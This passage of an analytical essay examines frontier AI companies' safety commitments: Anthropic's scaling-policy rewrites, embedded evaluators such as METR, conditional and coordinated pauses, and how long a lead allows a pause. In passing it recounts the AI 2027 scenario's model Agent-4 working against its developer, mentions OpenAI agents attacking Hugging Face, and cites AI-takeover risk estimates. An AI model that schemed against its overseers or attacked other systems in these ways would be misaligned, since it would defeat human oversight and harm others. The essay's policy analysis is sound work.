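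It is also hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a largely critical post, calls Anthropic's policy a likely "substantial catalyst" for the others. But at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, many companies promised to write such policies by February 2025, the month Meta published its own. Dubach therefore suggests in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the policies are alike. Both explanations may be partly right, since Anthropic's example probably helped shape what governments asked for in Seoul. If so, Anthropic influenced Meta more through governments than through recruits.

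A published policy is also weak evidence of restraint. The same critical post argues that Anthropic's policy never strictly required a pause. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones, and in February 2026 it moved away from hard commitments. By then, rivals had copied the idea of a scaling policy, but a firm promise to stop had not become normal in the industry.

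### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are a better test, because companies that adopt them give up some secrecy and the order of events is clear. Amodei made his promise on 12 September 2026. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that the heads of rival companies posted their agreement within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also adopt evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right" and promised nothing.

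The two companies then acted quite differently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

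| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, data and staff, agreed for each project |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Particular questions, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Length | Ongoing | Short pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
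| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Varies, but Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |

None of the projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and can choose which employees they speak to.

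Anthropic's offer has limits too. Its other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish. CNA also cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

Amodei's essay almost certainly prompted Altman's promise, which came within hours, but the cause of OpenAI's agreements is less certain. In the two months before the agreements, the White House had persuaded the leading developers to sign a voluntary accord that encouraged them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under that accord. An attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July had also put OpenAI under pressure.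 Politics may therefore have had more to do with the agreements than Amodei's example did.

### Practices that rivals did not copy

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed ways Anthropic's conduct seemed to contradict its mission. In October 2026 Amodei replied with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Two items on Amodei's list are evidence against the race-to-the-top mechanism.

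One is Anthropic's refusal to sell AI services to companies controlled from China, including those operating through other countries. As far as Amodei knew, Anthropic was the first frontier company to do this and still the only one.

The other is its strict filtering of biological questions, which is meant to stop people from using its models to make weapons. The filters also block a lot of legitimate research, and Amodei says that competitors sometimes win business by advertising that their models allow more. In those cases customers reward the less cautious company, which is the opposite of what the race to the top requires.

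Rivals copied a written policy, which costs little to adopt, though some took over a year. OpenAI copied embedded evaluators in a weaker form. Nobody copied the ban on sales, and competitors used the strict filters against Anthropic. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly as Amodei picked the last two to show how much Anthropic had sacrificed. But they suggest that a practice spreads less easily the more business a developer loses by adopting it, and a pause near a dangerous capability could lose a developer more business than any of these four practices.

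Even if a practice spreads widely, the developer that matters most may not adopt it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the "adoption problem", because safety requires every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices, and competition only encourages them to. It concludes that rules must also raise the minimum standard. It also notes that Anthropic has not claimed that the race to the top is enough without such rules.

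### Whether a company has to lead

Being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field, which Amodei calls "a real tension". Google's behaviour in 2026 is an example. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (The Business Times) reports that after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that the company's AI lab had to move faster. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) quotes the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying in November that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

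How much a company gains by leading is less clear, because Amodei has described it in different ways. In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. A footnote to the November essay says that the mechanism also works for a company that isn't leading, but "not quite as powerfully". Calvin's list included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

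His statements are consistent if a close second counts as being at the frontier. The company then needs to be good enough for recruits and customers to take it seriously, but it doesn't need a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI were about three weeks apart in August 2026, so both would qualify.

### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objected in December 2026 that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top on safety and one to superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's safety standards, the "top" that others are supposed to reach, are "woefully inadequate".

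The timing supports him. Anthropic passed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in 47 days, but OpenAI published its first scaling policy about three months after Anthropic did, and Meta published its first 17 months after. If these cases are typical, capabilities spread faster than safety practices.

The best reply is that the race to superintelligence would go on without Anthropic. Google was also trying to catch OpenAI, which was close behind Anthropic. Without Anthropic in first place, Google would have been nearly as far behind the leader, and the industry would have lost its main source of pressure for evaluators. This reply is weaker for the spring of 2026, when, by Amodei's account, Mythos gave Anthropic a lead of several months. It also leaves out any effect of Anthropic's spending and hiring on the pace of the whole field.

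Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices, so getting rivals to copy those choices is very valuable. Mowshowitz thinks careful work of this kind solves most problems with today's systems but will not be enough for superintelligence. He therefore thinks copying achieves less and the lost time matters more.

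Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. A leading company reduces it by a relative 10% through practices that others copy, then increases it by 5% by speeding up the field, which leaves 18.9%. A close second might reduce the risk by 8% and increase it by 2%, which leaves about 18.8%, so second place is slightly safer. If the second-place company had only half the leader's influence on others' practices, it would reduce the risk by 5% instead of 8%. The result would be 19.4%, and leading would be safer. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody has measured either effect.

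A company that chose second place for this reason would, however, have no lead to spend.

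## Promises to pause under stated conditions

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The company worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

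Here the follower stops and the leader keeps going, which can still give the leader more time. Suppose a careful leader is one month ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of a careless developer. If OpenAI stops, the leader's margin over its nearest competitor grows from one month to six, even before OpenAI's staff and computing power start to help.

OpenAI would decide for itself, though, whether the other project was careful enough, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a project's chance of building AGI within two years. A company that sees itself as more careful than its rivals may also never accept that one of them qualifies.

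OpenAI again cited the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. By April 2026 it had dropped the promise from its principles, according to Euronews (2026). Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology widely enough that nobody holds the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help a single project build AGI first, however careful that project is.

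### What a conditional pause consists of

Most later promises concern the developer's own models. Karnofsky's general formula for an "if-then commitment" is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development, if necessary, until they are. A reader quotes this formula in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

A promise of this kind needs five parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had all of them:

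- A capability threshold. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
- A test. Anthropic fully assessed a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with how efficiently the developer uses it) or after six months of smaller improvements.
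- Required safeguards. For the weapons threshold, these had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from thieves other than states.
- Something that stops. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.
- Someone who decides. This was the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

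The policy also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below it.

Under such a promise, the developer pauses from when the capability appears until the safeguards are ready, and does not pause if the safeguards are ready first. If the capability appears in month 12 and the safeguards are ready in month 15, the pause lasts three months, whether the nearest rival is one month behind or ten.

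A developer that prepares early enough can therefore keep its promise without giving up any of its lead. This is roughly what happened in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for the models that needed them. In its post on the later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, and that the policy prompted it to develop better filters for dangerous content.

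### A pause that companies might accept

When scaling policies were new, their supporters saw them as a realistic way to get a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky's first choice was a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on making AI more capable, but he supported scaling policies as a compromise because he knew most people didn't share his views. People who think dangerous AI is decades away lose little by agreeing to stop when tests find the danger, and the agreement gives those who think it is close a pause when it is most needed. But he also saw that companies might write weak policies and that people might treat voluntary promises as a substitute for regulation.

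Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He welcomed the public campaign for a pause but thought it lacked a concrete policy. He argued that a good scaling policy states what would make a developer stop and what must be true before it resumes, while a general call to stop omits the conditions for resuming. He wanted the public to support such policies and governments to eventually require them.

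Both arguments depend on tests giving clear enough results. They also depend on either a company keeping its promise while a rival catches up or a law taking effect in time to bind the rival too. Anthropic later found problems with each of these assumptions.

### From a safety floor to a significant lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* summarised the 2023 promise as a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic later said it had made this promise "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

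Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's promise to delay depend on competitors. One commitment applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and if necessary will hold back its research or releases "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

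Anthropic doesn't quantify a "significant" lead or define "soon". If it stops completely while its rivals continue at their normal speed, the clause can delay it only until its lead shrinks to the smallest one it would call significant. Suppose that minimum is two months and the safeguards need three months. With a six-month lead, Anthropic waits three months. With a four-month lead, it waits two months and may then resume a month before the safeguards are ready. With a one-month lead, the clause never applies. Under the 2023 promise, it would have waited three months in every case.

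The rewrite therefore replaced a minimum safety standard with a rule for spending a lead. Anthropic will use any lead beyond m for safety and keep the rest. But it hasn't said how large m is, so outsiders can't calculate in advance how long it would wait, and the company can choose m when the pressure to continue is greatest.

The rule also covers only very advanced models. Version 3.0 counted a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) requires either that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. If a normal year brought a ninefold improvement in effective compute, a doubled rate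 would mean roughly an 81-fold improvement. Constant or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

A model could become dangerous well before that. Anthropic still says it will keep protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as its existing ones, whatever its rivals do. But it no longer promises to wait for stronger safeguards if a more dangerous model needs them.

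The burden of proof has also moved. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model counted in favour of stricter safeguards, but the lead clause binds Anthropic only when there is clear evidence about its rivals. Rivals don't publish everything they know about their unreleased models, and when Anthropic can't tell how close they are, the clause doesn't require it to wait.

A second commitment partly fills this gap. Anthropic promises to delay until its safeguards are at least as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor near the frontier is careless. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but says it won't necessarily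 delay for this.

### How firm the old promise was

Anthropic's earlier policies had exceptions too. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a reckless rogue state. From October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

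Readers disagreed about what if-then commitments had implied. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought it would be strange to read Karnofsky's formula as a promise to delay only if others did. Another had pointed out that Karnofsky's piece discussed escape clauses and placed its main hope in government policy. Both are fair readings of the general formula. Anthropic's own earlier policy required it to stop by default, though a reckless rival could justify an exception. The lead clause now requires the company to stop only if it is ahead.

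Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that no check in the new policy can block a release, and that Anthropic is taking back its promise not to release potentially unsafe models. He adds that even the promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead holds only until the company changes its mind again. That is true of every version, since Anthropic could always revise its policy. His objection about releases is harder to answer, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have to approve a regular report on the company's risks, but the report doesn't have to conclude that the risks are acceptably low.

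Anthropic sets itself extra requirements if it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. The report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, and list what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use a rival as an excuse, though it can still go ahead.

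### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason for the rewrite is the fear of losing the lead to a less careful developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

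Anthropic also found that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended. Automated research raised the same difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like.

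A third difficulty is that a company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights against the most capable states, which describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. If the safeguards can never be ready, a pause of S − C months never ends, and keeping the promise means no longer competing to develop more capable models.

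Unclear tests alone don't explain why the rule should depend on rivals. They could equally justify more caution, which was the purpose of the old rule for doubtful cases. Impossible safeguards are a better reason, because a company shouldn't keep making a promise it expects to break. Even so, Anthropic could have kept a promise to delay for a fixed number of months, for example, without agreeing to stop forever.

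*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), mentions another justification. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pay for very expensive safeguards or even to pause. GovAI notes that Karnofsky, an early supporter of conditional promises, led the work on version 3.0. But the new clause creates an incentive too. A company that wants to continue now has a reason to decide that its lead isn't significant, even if it tells customers that its models are the best.

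### Later changes

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the lead clause. The April revision made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, and in version 3.4 Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Any company is already free to pause, and the statement sets no threshold or test, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

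In its roadmap of 19 October, the company said that policies on deploying dangerous models may need an additional part about the pace of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. He believes that developers can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is also a conditional promise, and the condition is a change in the company's own belief.

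In the same essay, Anthropic announced a delay, which Amodei presented as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay therefore did not result from a failed test.

### Rivals in the other companies' policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

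Under this clause, OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, even if the rival is close. Under Anthropic's lead clause, the expectation that a rival will soon catch up is enough to end the duty to delay. OpenAI's version is therefore stricter in a close race, provided the company really does check before it lowers anything.

The clause can still let the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 10, 8 and 2 on some scale. If the third releases a dangerous model, the clause could allow the other two to lower their safeguards to just above 2. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to limit this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, and it does so after a competitor has already gained an advantage.

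Google DeepMind made a more flexible promise. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions. In the September 2025 version, the company argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on what others did. It didn't say how large a lead it would need to adopt them alone, or set conditions like OpenAI's for relaxing its safeguards.

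### Stopping several developers with one failed test

All these clauses try to deal with a rival that keeps going. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that the rival should stop as well. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
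3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only after it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange such pauses. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could instead agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. Or they could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. In the strongest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

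Since all the participants stop, a developer that fails a test no longer loses its place, so it has less reason to hide the result. But the other developers lose time because of a test they didn't fail, so they have more reason to dispute the result. They might even suspect the leader of using a pause to protect its position. A shared auditor would help with both problems, since no developer would have to trust a competitor's account of its own model.

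False alarms do more harm, because one mistaken result stops several companies. The scheme restrains only those who take part, so the group's lead over the nearest outsider still limits how long it can pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A legal requirement would avoid most of that difficulty but would need a government willing to act. Anthropic later found that safety policy had made little progress at the US federal level.

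### One failed test with a rival a month behind

Suppose a leader's new model could replace its whole research staff, but tests show that the model's safeguards are inadequate. Better ones will take three months to develop. The nearest rival is one month behind, is working at full speed and has weak safeguards. The table applies each promise to this case as if the leader had made it, except for the Charter's promise, which is treated as the rival's.

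| Promise | What happens | Leader's position against this rival after three months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | The rival stops and helps, if it considers the leader careful | At least one month ahead if the leader continues; still in front if it pauses, because the rival is now its partner |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | The leader stops for three months, unless it uses the exception for reckless rivals | Two months behind |
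| Anthropic, since February 2026 | The leader may stop but doesn't have to | One month ahead if it continues |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | The leader stops, but may lower its requirements after the rival releases a comparable system | About level, if the rival releases as soon as it can |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | The leader may apply fewer safeguards if others don't apply them | Uncertain |
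| Coordinated pausing | Both developers stop for three months | One month ahead |

Under the old Anthropic promise, the leader produces a safer model but the careless rival moves ahead. Whether this lowers the total risk depends on how much more dangerous the rival's system is than the leader's unsafe one. The 2026 policy keeps the leader ahead, but possibly with a model whose safeguards the leader knows are inadequate. Under OpenAI's framework, the leader uses its whole one-month lead before relaxing anything.

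If the rival were six months behind instead, these differences would mostly disappear. The leader would stop for three months under Anthropic's old promise and under OpenAI's framework, and also under Anthropic's new policy if it was sure of the gap and still considered three months a significant lead. The wording therefore matters most in a close race, such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

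The rival's own safeguards can also change the result. If the rival one month behind could show that its model was safe, and no careless developer was close, Anthropic's 2026 policy would require Anthropic to delay until it matched that standard. Anthropic would then have to wait the full three months and would lose its lead to a rival with better safeguards.

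## Plans that say when to stop and for how long

Under a conditional promise, the length of a pause depends on how long the safeguards take. Other writers limit the pause to the length of the developer's lead over its nearest competitor. They also choose when it should start, usually around the time AI systems begin doing much of the research that produces their successors.

### The surgical pause

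The best-known call in 2023 for an AI pause asked for six months, starting immediately. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander described an alternative, the "surgical pause", which delays the six-month pause until just before someone invents dangerous AI.

In his example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The right pause then seems to be 1.9999 years, which lets the West use almost all of its lead for research and preparation and still finish first. That leaves a margin of about 53 minutes, so the figure is best read as an illustration of the general rule, which is to pause for slightly less than the lead.

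Alexander acknowledges that a developer may not know when it is close to dangerous AI or how large its lead is. Supporters of a surgical pause suggest being very conservative about both.

A leader can fairly easily be conservative about how long to pause. If it thinks it is four months ahead but could be only two, it can pause for a little under two. Being conservative about when to start has a bigger drawback. A leader that stops three months of work short of the danger spends its lead on a weaker system, and then has to cover those last three months with little or no lead left.

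### Clymer's threefold speed-up

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gave a number for the timing in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025). He wrote a rough playbook for Magma, the company from Karnofsky's scenario. In Clymer's version, Magma's only aim is to reduce the risk that AI systems or a group of people take over the world. It has to divide its resources among three goals: making its own systems safe, reducing the danger from other developers' systems and keeping its access to powerful AI.

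Clymer's trigger comes when AI makes AI software research more than about three times as fast. Until then, Magma prepares for later safety work but lets this slow its development of new capabilities by no more than about 5%.

He admits that this sounds reckless, but argues that advancing capabilities does little harm at this stage and gains Magma a lot. Past the threshold, the harm grows and the gains shrink, so slowing down probably becomes right at some point.

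The threefold speed-up is therefore the earliest point at which Magma might slow down, but Clymer doesn't say how long after that it should stop. He calls the figure fairly arbitrary and says the later timing is hard to decide. He also assumes AI will surpass top human experts in less than three years, so the whole plan is for a short race.

He describes three ways the period after the trigger could end:

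- Magma hands its research over to AI agents. They must be at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them accountable, and at least as capable in everything that matters for safety, including foreseeing the effects of their work.
- Magma and its competitors agree on a long pause. Clymer likes this outcome best and says it could happen at any time.
- Magma slows down alone until others decisively overtake it, which he calls "self-destruction".

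This plan sets no fixed length for Magma's slowdown. If trustworthy agents would take five months to build and the lead is three months, Magma must resume early, let its rivals overtake it, or persuade them to wait.

Clymer thinks the choice depends most on Magma's position in the race. A company among the front-runners may gain a lot by staying in. A company that is falling behind will probably have the most influence around the time AI surpasses human experts, so it should increase its safety spending then.

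Giving up first place could also make a company's warnings more believable. One reader guessed there was a 15% chance that the important developers would listen if OpenAI, then in the lead, shut down after a dangerous incident and called on the others to stop. The reader expected everyone to ignore a trailing company that did the same.

### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two endings, works through a slowdown month by month. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems make a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, through better methods rather than more computing power. But DeepCent, its Chinese rival, has stolen an earlier model and is only two months behind.

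OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks the company to stop using it. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is so close behind. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company and government representatives considers the question. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 in October to slow down.

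OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent model that makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December the two companies have systems of similar ability. In January OpenBrain has a more capable model that its staff can trust, and in February it is ahead again. The slowdown lasts about three months, and OpenBrain loses its two-month lead before the slowdown ends.

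OpenBrain never stops research altogether, but it loses its lead about as quickly as if it had, because it has gone back to a weaker system. The earlier formula for working at a fraction of normal speed leaves out this step back, since it covers only how fast the leader moves.

OpenBrain recovers because of government help that a company cannot count on. In November the US president effectively closes the projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. Without this help, OpenBrain would have emerged from the slowdown level with its rival or behind it.

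DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault but believes it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that seems to work. In this story, the leader's pause does not make the rival more careful.

Kokotajlo and colleagues started the slowdown ending from the same situation as the race ending, then asked what would most plausibly leave people in control. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't recommend the ending as a roadmap. The plan they recommend, which Mowshowitz introduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040.

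### How much delay each level of political will allows

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts plans by how much political will they need. He describes four plans and a fifth case in which hardly anyone tries.

| Plan | Time available for safety | Who has to be willing |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Several governments, under a strong international agreement |
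| B | 1–3 years | The US government, which secures the extra time |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading company, which spends its own lead |
| D | No set delay | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost none | Almost nobody, so the first task is to create political will |

In Plan C, a single company spends its lead. Anthropic's three-week lead in August 2026 was below that range. OpenBrain's two-month lead would just qualify, and the government's help then moves it towards Plan B.

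Plan A's ten years is more than 13 times the longest lead in Plan C and 60 times the shortest. No company could make up that difference by being more careful, because its rivals would overtake it in the first year.

Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These estimates don't isolate the effect of extra time, because Plan A combines a longer delay with much more spending on safety and a slower, more controlled takeoff.

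He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the leaders and staff of AI companies. The practical question for someone inside such a company is then how many of those two to nine months it could actually use.

### How long a lead lasts when rivals speed up

Suppose a leader stops completely with a lead of L months, measured at its rival's present pace. If the rival then works k times as fast, it catches up after L/k months. A four-month lead therefore allows a four-month pause at the rival's present pace, but only two months if the rival doubles its speed through AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces the next ones.

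The table gives the longest complete stop before the rival draws level.

| Lead at the rival's present pace | Same pace | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 or 11 days | 4 days |
| 2 months | 2 months | 40 days | 1 month | 12 days |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2.7 months | 2 months | 24 days |
| 9 months | 9 months | 6 months | 4.5 months | 54 days |

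A leader that wants to resume ahead has less time than this. For example, a developer with a four-month lead that wants to resume one month ahead can pause for three months if its rival keeps its pace. If the rival doubles its speed, it will close the four-month gap in two months, so the developer can pause for only one month.

*AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and assumes that automated research speeds up only the algorithms. On this assumption, doubling the speed of research makes overall progress only one and a half times as fast, so a developer with a four-month lead could pause for about 2.7 months before a rival with the same tools caught up. Tripling the speed of research, which is Clymer's trigger, would double the speed of overall progress and shorten that pause to two months.

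Rivals may also speed up gradually. If a rival's speed rises steadily and takes four months to double, a four-month lead allows a pause of about three months.

How soon the rival speeds up depends partly on whose AI it can use. Suppose a company moves twice as fast once its own models reach a certain level, and the leader stops at that level. Its rival doesn't have such models yet, so it has to cover the whole gap at the old pace, and the leader keeps its full four months. If the rival can use the leader's models or copy its methods, it speeds up at once and the leader has two months.

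The leader also has less time if it goes well past that level before stopping, unless it has widened its lead in the meantime. A rival that has already passed the level will cover the whole gap at double speed. Anthropic and OpenAI were so close in 2026 that both would probably have sped up at about the same time. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to speed up AI development across the industry.

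DeepCent's two-month gap in *AI 2027* already accounts for the AI systems DeepCent uses, so halving the gap again would be a mistake unless DeepCent sped up further. People who quote a lead in months rarely state what pace they assume.

### The case for stopping late

One reason to wait is that AI assistants could make safety research far more productive, as Larsen and colleagues argued in 2022. In Clymer's example, a tenfold speed-up lasting eight months would produce more than six years of progress at the normal rate. He concludes that developers should prepare to use such assistants.

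AI would speed up rivals as well as safety research, so whether to stop before or after the speed-up depends on both rates. If AI makes safety research *a* times as fast and rivals *k* times as fast, a lead of *L* months gives *aL/k* months of safety research at the old rate. With a four-month lead, tenfold safety research and rivals at double speed, stopping after the speed-up gives 20 months of research, compared with four months for stopping before it. But if safety research becomes only three times as fast and rivals five times, stopping late gives 2.4 months, so stopping early is better.

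In September 2026, Amodei defended pausing late rather than early. He thought a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compared studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

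His argument is strong for research that needs a capable model. It is weaker for laws, outside inspection and public debate, which could have benefited from the time in 2023. Amodei himself lists time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now.

GPT-4 gave OpenAI a lead of about a year in 2023, but by Amodei's account there was little to study then. There was plenty to study by August 2026, when the leader was only about three weeks ahead. Developers would have to slow down together, rather than rely on one developer's lead, to get the year or two that Amodei wanted.

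Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives a different reason to stop late. Delay has a downside even if nobody is racing, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom compares the choice to a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die of the disease first.

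He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If people would live another 40 years on average without it and another 1,400 after a successful launch, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the risk must be below one third.

He then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone and λ the rate at which safety work reduces it, as a share of the remaining risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the lower chance afterwards. Waiting longer then increases life expectancy as long as

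λp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

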